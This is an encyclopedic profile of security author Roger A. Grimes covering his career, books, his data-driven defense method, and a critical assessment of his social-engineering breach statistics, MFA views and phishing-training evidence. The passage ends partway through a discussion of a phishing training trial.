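# Roger A. Grimes: his career in computer security, his books and his public views

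## Who is Roger Grimes, and how did his career develop?

Roger A. Grimes is an American computer security consultant and author who has fought viruses and hackers since 1987, first as a hobby and later for a living. He works as a CISO Advisor at KnowBe4, a Florida company that sells security awareness training, which teaches employees to recognise, resist and report attacks. (A CISO, or chief information security officer, runs an organisation's computer security.)

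Most of Grimes's writing concerns two ways attackers get into computers. One is social engineering, which means tricking a person into doing something that helps the attacker, such as giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing is social engineering through an email or other message made to look like it comes from someone trustworthy. The other is unpatched software, which lacks an available update that fixes a known security flaw. For about twenty years, Grimes has told companies that they neglect both problems.

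Grimes himself supplied most of the dates and job titles in his career, in prefaces, interviews and the short biographies that publishers print with his work. The fullest accounts are the preface to his *Taming the Hacking Storm* (2025) and an interview with KnowBe4 colleagues, Security Masterminds' *Why a Data-Driven cybersecurity Defense Will Protect Your Organization*. The two agree on the outline of his career but differ on some details.

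### From accounting to computer viruses

Grimes earned an accounting degree from Old Dominion University in Virginia and passed the certified public accountant exam. He had little interest in computers growing up, but in 1987 he bought one to write term papers at home. He told Security Masterminds that within six months he was caught up in fighting hackers and viruses.

Grimes mostly credits his interest in harmful programs to *FluShot Plus*, a book by the early antivirus programmer Ross Greenberg. Greenberg had invited hackers to attack a test system that he thought was secure, and they kept getting in. Clifford Stoll's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989) then got Grimes interested in the people behind such programs as well. Stoll tracked a West German hacker with the help of a honeypot, a decoy system that exists only to attract intruders and record what they do. Grimes later ran eight honeypots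 of his own and wrote a book on the subject.

PC viruses were still so rare that Grimes remembers a *PC Magazine* columnist declaring them a hoax. Anyone who suspected an infection had to find a program that detected that particular virus, then a second program to remove it, if one could be found. John McAfee, the founder of the antivirus company that still carries his name, was working on a scanner that could look for many viruses at once. He needed people to disassemble the viruses, which meant turning their machine code back into assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions, and using that to work out what each virus did.

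McAfee would not give virus samples to strangers, so a newcomer had to bring one. Grimes heard that a local bank had an infection. He printed letterhead and business cards for a made-up "PC Antivirus Research Foundation", put on a corduroy suit, and ended up advising a boardroom of senior vice presidents. He left with the virus, and the bank sent him to Old Dominion's computer lab, which gave him two more. Grimes, who later made a career of warning against this kind of social engineering, concedes that his ethics were more flexible at that age. In the same interview, he lists membership of the foundation among his early credentials some minutes before explaining that it never existed.

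He then learned assembly language and disassembled DOS viruses for McAfee without pay. In the podcast, samples came every few weeks or months at first, and by 1991 dozens could arrive in a day. In the preface, this increase took less than two years. He was a computer trainer in the podcast when he got the first virus, but in the preface he was an accountant whose job suffered because of the virus work that followed. These differences are unsurprising in memories more than thirty years old and don't affect the account of his later career. In both versions, McAfee built a company with a full-time staff that did not include Grimes.

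By then he was consulting on the side. He recalls advising large banks and the US Navy, and appearing in a March 1992 *Newsweek* article about Michelangelo, a virus that damaged hard drives. An early publisher's biography, O'Reilly's *Roger A. Grimes*, lists the same kinds of clients, plus universities, and nine years of professional antivirus consulting.

### The day jobs, and the move to security

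Grimes worked in accounting for a year. He says he spent his time on the firm's computers and finished almost none of his assigned work. He moved to ExecuTrain, a company that taught people to use PCs, where he discovered that he had severe stage fright but was still a good speaker. He then repaired PCs, looked after networks and supervised other technicians before becoming regional director of networks and technology for a large healthcare organisation, and later vice president of information services at a mid-sized hospitality company. He admits that he neglected these jobs too, reading about malware when his bosses thought he was working on budgets.

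In April 2003 Grimes decided to leave his job as vice president and work only in computer security. He reasoned that there would be many more computers, even if a smaller share of them came under attack. The timing looked poor because police were finally arresting hackers and antivirus programs were getting more accurate, so the problem might have been close to a solution.

KnowBe4 describes Grimes as a professional of more than 38 years' standing, but it counts from 1987, when he took up security as a hobby. For about the first sixteen years, security was a sideline to his other work, though at times a paid one. He has worked in the field full-time since 2003, or about 23 years.

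### Foundstone, and the McAfee entry

Fairly soon after the move, he was working for Foundstone, a security company, where he taught hacking and carried out penetration tests. In these tests, a client hires someone to break into its systems to find weak points before criminals do.

Grimes likes to cite his record as a penetration tester. The biography in his white paper *Fixing the Internet* (2011) says he had done the work for nine years and had broken into every company, site and device he was hired to test within an hour, except for one that took three hours. He repeated the claim to IT World Canada while he was at Microsoft, but said it covered "the last 20 years". The two periods are inconsistent, because nine years of experience in 2011 could have become about sixteen at most before he left Microsoft. The claim rests on his word. He adds that he is only an average attacker, and that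 he got in quickly because clients had not taken simple precautions they had known about for decades.

Biographies of Grimes regularly list McAfee, Foundstone and Microsoft among the companies where he has worked. Examples include *Cybersecurity Veteran*, a University of New Haven article by Kispert (2021), and *Roger Grimes*, a speaker's page from RSA Conference, a large security event. But his virus work for John McAfee was unpaid, and Grimes says he never got a job at the company.

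McAfee's takeover of Foundstone may explain the entry. The company completed the purchase in November 2004 for 86 million dollars in cash (Zawya, 2004). According to the author's note in Grimes's *Professional Windows Desktop and Server Hardening* (2006), he was teaching Foundstone's "Ultimate Hacking" classes at the time, so he was by then working for a company that McAfee owned. But the note lists McAfee itself only as one of the enterprises he had consulted for. "Worked at McAfee" is therefore defensible, but a reader who knows the John McAfee story would probably misunderstand it.

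### Microsoft, 2007 to about 2018

Grimes joined Microsoft in February 2007. The 2011 white paper lists his title as Principal Security Architect for the whole period, but earlier biographies give a more junior one. Wob's *Books by Roger A. Grimes*, a bookseller's page, lists him as a senior security consultant on Microsoft's ACE team. The *Boston Review* printed the same rank, without the team, beside *Protecting the Internet*, his contribution to a forum on web security. He evidently started as a consultant and had the higher title by June 2011. He says he spent ten years at the company, though the dates allow for slightly more, since KnowBe4 announced his appointment in May 2018.

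The ACE team was an in-house consultancy. Brad Gobble, who managed its infrastructure group, wrote in *About ACE's Infrastructure Security Team* that it advised Microsoft's business units on staying reasonably secure while still getting their work done. It gave guidance and left responsibility with the system's owner. The team later offered the same services to outside customers of Microsoft's consulting arm.

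Grimes's clients ranged from Fortune 100 companies to small businesses, and many of them called after hackers had broken in. He installed the advanced defenses of the day: smart cards, hardware tokens that generate login codes, and intrusion detection, which watches a network for signs of an attacker. He told Security Masterminds that every client who got the best of this equipment suffered another break-in through social engineering or unpatched software. He complained most about Java. He would tell a client to patch it, come back a year later, and find it still unpatched because the update broke other software the business needed.

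Consultants called in after a break-in mostly see companies whose defenses failed, so Grimes's account of "every client" is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is still good evidence of what he saw, and that experience changed his career. He set out the lesson in a 2015 Microsoft white paper, which began what he calls data-driven defense.

### The InfoWorld and CSO column

Grimes became security columnist of *InfoWorld*, a trade magazine for people who run corporate computer systems, in August 2005, before he joined Microsoft. He wrote weekly for it and its sister publication *CSO* until 2019, by which time he had left Microsoft. He was already an established freelance writer when the column began. Eyrolles' *Roger A. Grimes*, a French bookseller's page with the biography from his honeypots book, credits him with 150 articles for *Windows IT Pro*, *Network Magazine*, *InfoWorld* and others.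 He also used the column to launch his own projects, such as *Fixing the Internet*, whose first public draft he introduced there in May 2008.

Grimes regularly wrote about patching, phishing, the weakness of antivirus software, the anonymity of the Internet, and Microsoft. In a piece from about 2005, which IT World Canada reprinted, he argued that replacing Windows would not end anyone's security problems, because harmful code existed before Microsoft and would exist after it. He wrote that real security would require strong proof of identity, less anonymity, fewer features, and programmers who learn security from the start. He acknowledged that Microsoft had changed course far too late.

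His main evidence was that Apache 2.0, the leading open-source web server, had accumulated 25 announced vulnerabilities since March 2003, compared with two or three for Microsoft's competing product, IIS 6. Apache also ran 79 percent of the world's web sites and IIS ran 19 percent, so popularity might explain the gap. If it didn't, he wrote, Apache had to be the weaker program. He did not mention another possible explanation, which is that an open-source project fixes its flaws in public while a company can fix some of its own quietly.

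Grimes did not yet work for Microsoft when he wrote this, but around that time he wrote course material for the company, held its Most Valuable Professional award for outside experts, and created and led a public "Hack IIS 6" contest. The note under the reprint describes him only as a security veteran who had consulted for many Fortune 500 companies.

*11 Sure Signs You've Been Hacked*, a later article closer to his usual manner, is a practical list for ordinary users. He wrote it for *InfoWorld*, and *CIO* reprinted it in February 2014. He opens by calling antivirus scanners "horrifically inaccurate", especially against attacks less than a day old, because an attacker can make a known program unrecognisable by changing a few bytes. One sign of hacking is a fake virus warning, which means the computer has already been compromised, usually through an outdated copy of Java or an Adobe program.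 Others are browser toolbars that nobody installed, passwords that stop working, and a mouse pointer that moves by itself and makes sensible selections. His advice in nearly every case is to wipe the machine and restore it to a known good state, because nobody can fully trust a compromised computer again. He ends by tracing most hacking to three causes: unpatched software, harmful programs that users run themselves, and phishing emails. He still holds this position, apart from the emphasis on the second cause.

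By then Grimes's conflict of interest was disclosed in a one-line author's note at the foot of CIO's reprint, which identifies him as a Principal Security Architect at Microsoft. The article itself doesn't mention the conflict, although the outdated programs it blames belong to other companies and Autoruns, the free tool he recommends for finding malware, comes from Microsoft. He also told IT World Canada that attackers exploited Java and three Adobe products most, and that Windows, browser plug-ins aside, was not in the top ten. Java and Flash were favourite targets in those years, so the advice was sound, but it also suited his employer.

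### KnowBe4 since 2018

On 10 May 2018 KnowBe4 (2018) announced that Grimes was joining as its "data-driven defence evangelist". He said in the announcement that social engineering played a part in 93 percent of successful data breaches, so working on any other security problem would be "an inefficient use of my time". The podcast gives a more personal account, in which he got depressed after years of installing advanced tools that failed to keep attackers out, decided he was fighting the wrong problem, and chose a company that was fighting the right one. He already had a link to the company through Kevin Mitnick, the former hacker who helped design its training and one of the people Grimes had profiled in a book the year before.

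The Daily Swig's *Prominent security evangelists say their credibility rests on sharing technical expertise* describes a technology evangelist as part company spokesperson and part public teacher. In it, Javvad Malik, who does similar work to Grimes at KnowBe4, compares the job to walking a tightrope. KnowBe4 also lends its advocates to other organisations as guest speakers. Some of Grimes's posts on the company blog teach, while others promote the company. KnowBe4's *Roger Grimes*, his page on the blog, lists a critical look at a new Google login protection, which he likes but considers hackable, and "My Favorite 5 KnowBe4 Agents", about his employer's AI products.

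Grimes says that social engineering is the biggest problem in security, and he works for a company that sells training to counter it. He held this view before he took the job, which counts in his favour, but since 2018 he has not been a neutral source on whether such training works.

His title has since changed from evangelist to CISO Advisor. The 2025 book still uses the old title, but KnowBe4's speaker page listed the new one by February 2026. World Economic Forum's *Roger A. Grimes* gives both, with the old title at the top and the new one in the text below. KnowBe4 has also advertised for a CISO Advisor in Tokyo, so the post isn't unique to him. His listed speaking topics are AI, hacking, cyber defense, social engineering, quantum computing and multifactor authentication, which requires two or more kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a code.

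### Books

Grimes's books have changed with his career. The early ones are manuals for people who run Windows. Those published since 2017 are for a wider audience, and most cover a single threat.

| Book | Publisher, year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Malicious Mobile Code* | O'Reilly, 2001 | Viruses, worms and other harmful programs on Windows |
| *Honeypots for Windows* | Apress, 2005 | Building decoy Windows computers and studying what they catch |
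| *Professional Windows Desktop and Server Hardening* | Wrox, 2006 | Configuring Windows to resist attack |
| *Hacking the Hacker* | Wiley, 2017 | Profiles of security experts, with introductions to their fields |
| *A Data-Driven Computer Defense* | Self-published, 2017 | Matching defenses to the attacks an organisation really faces |
| *Cryptography Apocalypse* | Wiley, 2019 | Preparing for quantum computers that can break current encryption |
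| *Hacking Multifactor Authentication* | Wiley, 2020 | How attackers get around multifactor logins |
| *Ransomware Protection Playbook* | Wiley, 2021 | Preventing and surviving malware that locks up data for ransom |
| *Fighting Phishing* | Wiley, 2024 | Policies, tools and training against social engineering |
| *Taming the Hacking Storm* | Wiley, 2025 | A plan for making the whole Internet safer |
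| *How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses* | 2026 | Attacks that use or target AI, and the quantum threat |

*Hacking the Hacker* differs from Grimes's other books because most of its chapters are about other people. It profiles 26 hackers, researchers, writers and other defenders, and introduces the profiles with plain explanations of the technology. In O'Reilly's listing, for example, a chapter on cryptography comes just before the one on Martin Hellman, who helped invent public-key encryption. When Grimes had written 13 books, he told Security Masterminds that he had written 12 of them for the money and that *A Data-Driven Computer Defense* was the only one he really cared about.

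The number of books given in his biographies rose from ten in 2018 to twelve in 2021 and fifteen in 2025, and the RSA Conference page now gives sixteen. According to the 2011 white paper, he had by then written four books alone, co-written one and contributed to three more, for a total of eight. Adding the eight titles in the table from 2017 onward makes sixteen, so the current figure very probably includes the four books he wrote only in part.

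The number of articles is harder to check. The stated total rose from over 300 in 2011 to over 1,000 in 2018, about 100 a year, which is twice what a weekly column produces. Blog posts may account for the difference, since the 2011 biography describes him as a "columnist\blogger". The latest biographies give a total of 1,500 or 1,600.

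## What is data-driven defense, and does the evidence support it?

Data-driven defense is Grimes's method for deciding how to spend a security budget. An organisation finds out how attackers have got into its computers, ranks the threats by that evidence, and pays for defenses in the same order. Grimes described the method in *Implementing a Data-Driven Computer Security Defense*, his 2015 white paper for Microsoft, and expanded it into the book *A Data-Driven Computer Defense*.

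### Why defenses don't match attacks

Grimes begins the white paper with an analogy about two armies. The bad army keeps breaking through the good army's left flank, but the good army leaves its troops evenly spread, strengthens its right, or moves men from the left to anti-aircraft guns because of a rumour that the enemy might one day attack from the sky. He thinks most companies defend their computers this way. In 2015 he named unpatched software as the main way attackers get in and social engineering as the other major one. Yet companies put most of their effort into two-factor logins, intrusion detection and firewalls. He considers these worth having, but they don't directly address either problem.

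He gives several reasons for the mismatch. New threats arrive constantly and old ones rarely go away, so defenders don't have time to compare them and end up treating them all as equally urgent. Defenders also often measure the wrong things. A company can list the malware its scanner removed, but can't say how it got in or how long it was there. Communication is also poor. Grimes suggests asking a company's security staff to name its number one threat. He says they rarely give the same answer with data to support it.

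A hypothetical firm has 1,000 computers with 20 programs on each, or 20,000 installations. It reports that 95 percent of them are fully patched, which leaves 1,000 that are not. If those are all programs that nobody attacks, the firm is in good shape. If they are all copies of one heavily attacked program, every computer is open to attack, even though the firm still reports 95 percent.

In the white paper, Grimes cites Cisco's 2014 security report for the finding that, in some years, a single unpatched program was behind as many as 91 percent of successful web attacks. He later identified the program as Java, but overstated the statistic, writing in 2020 that Java had caused 91 percent of malicious web breaches "for nearly a decade".

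The people in charge of patching had career reasons to leave such programs alone, as well as the risk of breaking other software. Their employers rewarded them for the overall patching rate, and Grimes says that causing an outage is more likely to get someone fired than leaving a high-risk program unpatched.

His best example of data changing a defense is Conficker, a 2008 worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). It could spread through a software flaw, by guessing the passwords of shared folders, or by running automatically from a USB drive. At first people blamed unpatched software. Microsoft then measured how often each route succeeded and found that weak passwords and USB drives caused most infections. It released an update that stopped programs from running automatically from USB drives, and Grimes reports that infections fell significantly. He gives no figures,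 and this is Microsoft's account of its own success. Still, a customer who fixed only the software flaw would have left the two more common routes open.

### The six steps

The method starts with collecting information about threats. Grimes wants a company to look first at its own history of break-ins, then at news from partners and its industry, and then at reports from vendors and the rest of the world. A routine scan will find thousands of vulnerabilities and label many of them critical, so the company also has to ask which ones an attacker is likely to use against it.

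It then ranks the risks. The usual formula multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the damage it could do, and Grimes mostly wants to improve the estimate of likelihood. He would rank attacks that have already worked against the company above theoretical ones, unless the company has since fixed the weakness. He warns against relying on gut feeling, because people fear sharks more than the drive to the beach, which is far more dangerous. He also criticises managers who interrupt work on common attacks to deal with a rare one that a hired penetration tester used. He cares most about how an attacker first got in, which he calls the root cause, rather than what the attacker did next.

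The third step is a communications plan, meant to ensure that everyone can name the biggest threats. Senior managers need the ranking because they decide how much risk to accept, and other employees need it to recognise attacks.

Next the company chooses measurements, each tied to a particular threat. If unpatched Java is the main problem, it should track the percentage of Java installations with current patches. The number of malicious programs a scanner blocked is less useful than the number it missed. Microsoft was testing a way to measure how long missed malware stayed active. Its Windows computers logged when each unexpected program first ran, so staff could compare that time with when a scanner caught it.

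The company selects defenses only at the fifth step, and it prefers those that keep attackers out. Grimes wants anyone who proposes a product to walk through a realistic attack and show exactly where the product would stop it. One of his examples is "pass the hash", in which an intruder steals a hash, the scrambled form of a password that Windows stores, and uses it to log in to other computers. Companies often respond by buying smart cards, which rarely stop the attack. An intruder also needs administrator rights to steal the hashes, and someone with those rights can already do almost anything.

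Finally, the company reviews the results and repeats the process, because the top threats change. In Grimes's rough timeline, the top threats were boot viruses in the late 1980s, malicious emails in the 1990s and 2000s, and hacked websites and social engineering after 2010.

Most of this is sensible management, and the emphasis on root causes is the most distinctive part. Microsoft drew on hundreds of client engagements for the white paper, but Grimes doesn't compare companies that used the method with companies that didn't. The case that it reduces break-ins therefore rests on reasoning and examples.

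### How people received it

Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, linked to the white paper on his blog, Schneier on Security (2015), and called it "interesting". Grimes recommends Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* in the paper. One reader of the blog refused to accept a licence agreement just to read the paper and doubted that Microsoft was the best adviser on security. Another, who said Grimes had a good reputation, replied that he would rather read the paper and learn something. IT World Canada presented the paper as help for security chiefs with too many threats and too little money. KnowBe4 recommended it in *Fixing the #1 Problem in Computer Security* and highlighted its support for employee training.

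The first edition of the book had a slightly longer title, *A Data-Driven Computer Security Defense*. Its ten chapters cover what is wrong with current defenses, a better method, and how to introduce it. Ben Rothke, reviewing it in Security Boulevard's *Ben's Book of the Month* (2018), praised its "excellent advice" and practicality. But he seems to have misunderstood the method, which he described as moving the line of defense from the network to the data layer. In the white paper, "data" means evidence about attacks, and the method applies to networks as much as to anything else.

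### Does social engineering cause 70 to 90 percent of breaches?

Grimes's best-known statistic is that social engineering causes 70 to 90 percent of malicious data breaches. He usually adds that unpatched software causes 20 to 40 percent, and everything else 1 to 10 percent. *Social Engineering & Phishing Cause 70-90% of Malicious Breaches* (Grimes, 2020) explains where the 70 to 90 percent figure came from.

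Grimes downloaded the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database of breaches, which had about 12,000 entries going back to 2005, and looked for the root cause of each one. Many entries listed none. Others listed "ransomware", which he doesn't accept as a root cause because the attacker must have got in somehow before locking up the data. He searched news articles and other databases, and phoned and emailed people involved. Some refused to talk and a few didn't know the cause. Many made him sign non-disclosure agreements, so he won't publish the data.

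He also had to decide which breaches were malicious. He left out records sent to the wrong person if the recipient did nothing harmful with them. He included every ransomware attack, and any unsecured database found by a well-meaning researcher, even if there was no evidence that a criminal had found it too. The 70 to 90 percent range reflects different time periods and ways of counting. Social engineering accounted for a larger share of incidents than of stolen records, because unpatched software often caused the largest breaches, such as the one at the credit bureau Equifax.

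Grimes is open about these choices and the possible bias from his job at KnowBe4, but outsiders can't check how he classified the doubtful cases. Public accounts of breaches may also be biased toward his conclusion. A writer in Security Magazine complains that they rarely give a root cause and that, when they do, it is nearly always phishing or some other human error.

For readers who don't trust his data, Grimes points to a review of 100 industry reports by his KnowBe4 colleague Javvad Malik. In 2020 he wrote that all 100 put social engineering first. *Social Engineering Is the Number One Cybersecurity Problem by Far* (2023) says only that a "vast majority" did. He also listed figures from other organisations, but they don't all measure the same thing. IBM's 41 percent is the share of incidents that began with phishing, for example, while the British government's 83 percent concerns phishing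 attempts.

Two large annual reports now rank software flaws first. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, with data from almost a hundred contributors. *M-Trends 2026* covers break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025.

| Cause | Grimes | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 20–40% | 31% | 32% |
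| Social engineering | 70–90% | 22% (phishing 16%, pretexting 6%) | 17% (voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6%) |
| Stolen credentials | No separate figure | 13% | 9% |

(Pretexting means winning someone's trust with a made-up story, often over the phone.)

Verizon and Mandiant classify each breach by the first step that investigators could identify. Software flaws account for 31 or 32 percent, which leaves at most 69 percent for all other causes combined, so social engineering can't reach 70 percent when breaches are counted this way.

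Grimes would object that stolen credentials are themselves an outcome, probably of a criminal tricking someone. If that were true in every case, social engineering's share would rise to 35 percent in Verizon's data, slightly more than that of software flaws but only half of the minimum he claims. In Mandiant's data, it would rise to 26 percent, still less than that of software flaws.

Overlap between categories probably explains much of the remaining gap. Grimes's own categories must overlap, because if social engineering alone caused 90 percent of breaches, only 10 percent would be left for unpatched software, and his minimum for that is 20 percent. In the 2023 post he wrote that social engineering was "involved" in at least 70 percent of cases, and an attack can easily involve both social engineering and unpatched software. In one example from the white paper, an employee follows a link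 in a phishing email and the web page installs malware through a flaw in unpatched Java. Verizon's figures for stolen credentials also depend on what is counted. Attackers used them as the first step in 13 percent of breaches, but at some point in 39 percent.

Verizon's closest figure to Grimes's is for the "human element", a much wider category than social engineering, which played a part in 62 percent of breaches. The previous year's total was 60 percent, and DomainTools reproduces the breakdown: credential abuse 32 percent, social engineering 23 percent, errors 14 percent and interaction with malware 7 percent. Some breaches fall into more than one group.

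The results also depend on which cases an organisation sees. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) points out that a company that sells email security will mostly see email attacks. Mandiant's statistics cover targeted attacks. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* found that phishing was the most common way attackers got in that quarter, at over a third of the cases where its incident response team could identify the entry method. Grimes argues that his figure is too low, if anything, because scams against people at home rarely appear in such reports. He is probably right about the scams, but his figure is for data breaches.

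Social engineering is clearly one of the two or three main causes of breaches. The 70 to 90 percent figure is too high for breaches that start with social engineering. It might be right for breaches that involve social engineering at any stage, but the evidence for that is private.

### When did social engineering become number one?

In the 2015 white paper, Grimes called unpatched software the primary way attackers first got in. By 2020 he put social engineering first, writing that it had regained the lead after browser and operating system makers dealt with the Java problem. His explanation is plausible, and someone who follows the data should change his ranking when the data change.

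His later accounts leave out the switch and don't fit what he wrote in 2015. In *If Social Engineering Is 70% - 90% of Attacks, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?* (November 2024), Grimes wrote that he had noticed "over a decade ago" that social engineering was the primary cause, which would be before the white paper. Two months later he told SiliconANGLE that it had been number one by far "since the beginning of computers" (*How training and awareness are reshaping cyber defense strategies*, 2025).

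By then he worked for KnowBe4, which sells employee security training. The job didn't necessarily change his mind, since the white paper had already called such training "woefully under-utilized". But he has been selective with outside evidence. In the 2023 post he cited a Mandiant figure of 33 percent to support his estimate for unpatched software, without mentioning that Mandiant ranked software flaws above phishing. Mandiant has ranked software flaws first every year since 2020.

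### Which software flaws matter?

Grimes's figure of 20 to 40 percent for unpatched software is better supported, since Verizon's and Mandiant's figures are both near the middle of that range. But their figures include all exploited flaws, even zero-days, which attackers use before a fix is available. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. Prompt patching could therefore have prevented less than 31 or 32 percent of break-ins, though the reports don't show how much less.

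He also says that attackers only ever exploit 2 to 4 percent of published vulnerabilities. Grimes (2021), in *How to Be a Better Patcher*, took the lower figure from research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which found that attackers were actively using less than 2 percent. He took the higher figure from a paper that found public exploit code, meaning a published program for using the flaw, for 4.1 percent of vulnerabilities. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether anyone had used that code in a real attack. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also states in *BOD 22-01*, its patching order to federal agencies, that attackers have used less than 4 percent of known vulnerabilities.

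More recent counts vary widely. Verizon counted 1,526 entries in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities as of February 2026. That is about 0.5 percent of the 306,861 published vulnerabilities that Root Evidence (2025) counted in August 2025. A broader list from the company VulnCheck had 4,017 entries, or 1.3 percent. Empirical Security says in *The KEV Paradox* that it tracks more than 17,000 exploited vulnerabilities and has seen no exploitation of roughly 94 percent of those published, which implies that about 6 percent have been exploited. The company sells help with deciding what to patch, and an attempt to exploit a flaw doesn't always lead to a break-in. Grimes now puts the figure below 1 percent in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* (2026).

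His main advice, to patch everything if possible but start with the flaws attackers are using, holds for any of these numbers. He contrasts those flaws with Meltdown and Spectre, two alarming flaws in computer processors. Companies rushed to install the patches, some of which made computers freeze or restart. More than three years later, Grimes knew of no real attack that had used either flaw.

Verizon's patching data support setting priorities, because organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities on their systems that were listed in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. Grimes recommends the free catalogue as a guide. It is a good start but probably not enough, because Empirical Security calculates that it covers at most 8.7 percent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploit.

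### Can past attacks predict new ones?

The main objection to data-driven defense is that past attacks may be a poor guide to new ones. Grimes replies that a company's history is only a starting point, which it should adjust when outsiders warn of something new. He gives the example of Microsoft and others telling everyone to install a patch a few days before the Blaster worm infected millions of computers. He says a company should also keep collecting local data and repeating the cycle, so that it notices a new kind of attack early.

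Verizon found some support for relying on recent history, at least for software flaws. Its analysts used about 1.4 million observations of roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years to estimate how likely attackers were to exploit a flaw again in the next 30 days. The probability fell by about half after 30 days without an attack, then halved again by 90 days and once more by about nine months. After a year, it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had ever exploited. The analysts caution that AI could change this pattern by making new exploits easier to develop.

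These data are worldwide, though, and Grimes gives priority to a company's own data. A small business may have had only one or two break-ins, too few for a useful ranking, so it would have to rely more on its industry's experience.

The method is less suited to very fast attacks. Grimes acknowledges that in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected most of the Internet's unpatched SQL database servers within ten minutes, before most defenders had woken up. A company that waited for its own data would have acted too late, and only companies that had already installed the patch were safe.

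## What does he advise against phishing, and does training work?

In *Fighting Phishing*, Grimes and Just (2024) divide the defenses against social engineering into policies, technical tools and education, and argue that a company needs all three. The book is Grimes's fullest guide to social engineering, which he ranks as the top threat.

A good policy can stop a fraud even when the employee believes it. In the N2K CyberWire podcast interview *Fighting off phishing* (2024), Grimes gives the example of a request for a large, secret payment. If the company requires an invoice and checks by the accounts department, and fires people who skip these steps, the employee is unlikely to send the money.

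The technical tools keep harmful messages away from staff or limit the damage. They include content filters, malware scanners, patching and password managers. The book also has a chapter on SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards that help a mail server check whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address.

Some messages will still get through, so Grimes teaches people to notice when a message arrives unexpectedly and asks for something its sender has never asked for before. Anyone who gets such a message should check the request through a channel they trust more. The rule doesn't depend on spelling mistakes, so it should also work against well-written phishing. Grimes says it covers most but not all attacks, and it would miss a fake invoice from a scammer posing as a regular supplier.

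Grimes sets out a training schedule in *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, a white paper he wrote with Kraemer. New employees get 30 to 60 minutes of training, which they repeat at least once a year. At least once a month, everyone also gets three to five minutes of training and a simulated phishing test.

### How a simulated phishing test works

The company tests employees before any training to get a baseline. It tells them that it runs tests but not when. An administrator or the software then picks emails from a library of templates, many of which imitate real phishing, and sends different ones to different people at different times.

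An employee fails the test by clicking the link, entering a password or downloading a file, but not by just opening the email. Anyone who fails sees a page right away that points out the warning signs they missed. Anyone who spots the email should report it, ideally with a button in the mail program. People who fail repeatedly get more training or individual coaching, which Grimes doesn't want them to see as punishment. He also advises against test emails with fake promises of raises or bonuses, because they upset people more than they help.

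The "phish-prone percentage" is KnowBe4's term for the share of employees who fail a phishing test. It depends heavily on the email used, although the name suggests a fixed trait of the workforce. Grimes and Kraemer report a failure rate of 7.1 percent when KnowBe4's software matched templates to each user's level, compared with 2.7 percent when administrators chose the templates or the system picked them at random. A company could therefore lower its percentage just by sending emails that are easier to spot.

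### Why he distrusts most multifactor logins

Grimes has warned about weak multifactor authentication (MFA) for years, including in his 2020 book *Hacking Multifactor Authentication*. He told IT Security Guru (2022) that about 90 to 95 percent of MFA is as easy to hack as the passwords it is meant to replace. He includes in that share codes sent by text or voice call, other one-time codes, and prompts that ask the user to approve a login on a phone. An attacker can trick the user into handing over the code or approving the attacker's login.

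Passkeys and other logins that use the FIDO standard don't have this weakness. The user's device holds a secret key for each site, which the browser will use only at the genuine site's address, and the user has no code to give to a fake one.

In *Do Not Use Easily Phishable MFA and That Is Most MFA!*, Grimes (2022) tells everyone to use MFA where they can and to choose a phishing-resistant kind if they have a choice. KnowBe4 went further in its advertisement for his webinar, writing that it was "simply not true" that MFA makes people significantly less likely to be hacked.

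Microsoft (2019) took the opposite view, that any form of MFA protects a user from most attacks. Only about 10 percent of its users had strong logins at the time, so attackers had many easier targets. Microsoft agreed that FIDO logins were much harder to break. Grimes's figure is for how much MFA an attacker could get around, while Microsoft's claim is about how many attacks MFA stops in practice. For example, MFA can stop someone who guesses passwords in bulk, because that attacker never asks the victim for a code. "As easy as a password" is fair for phishing but too strong for attacks in general, though Microsoft's argument gets weaker as more people adopt MFA and attackers adapt.

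Even a passkey doesn't protect the cookie, a small file that a site gives the browser after any login to show that the user has already logged in. A thief who copies it may be able to use the account. In *I Love Device-Bound Session Credentials, But They Are Still Phishable and Hackable*, Grimes (2026) reviews Google's answer to this problem. The browser creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in the computer's security chip. The site then issues cookies that expire within minutes, and only the computer with that chip can renew them, so a stolen cookie soon becomes useless on another machine.

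Grimes expects this to stop millions of attacks of the current kind. But it doesn't help if an attacker controls the computer, and a user can still fall for a fake request to log in again, which might register the attacker's device instead. He also guesses that 99 percent of sites won't adopt it unless forced to, and says that FIDO, after more than ten years, still doesn't work on even 1 percent of websites. Counting sites understates the benefit, however, because a few large services hold many of the accounts attackers want. Grimes notes that Gmail already uses the new protection.

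### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. The trial ran for eight active months between January and October 2023.

The organisation randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for. In the fifth, the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message. Each employee received one test a month. The "ten campaigns" in descriptions of the trial are ten different emails, and each person received at most eight of them.

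The four trained groups had an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 12.0 percent against 13.8 percent when averaged across the ten emails. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

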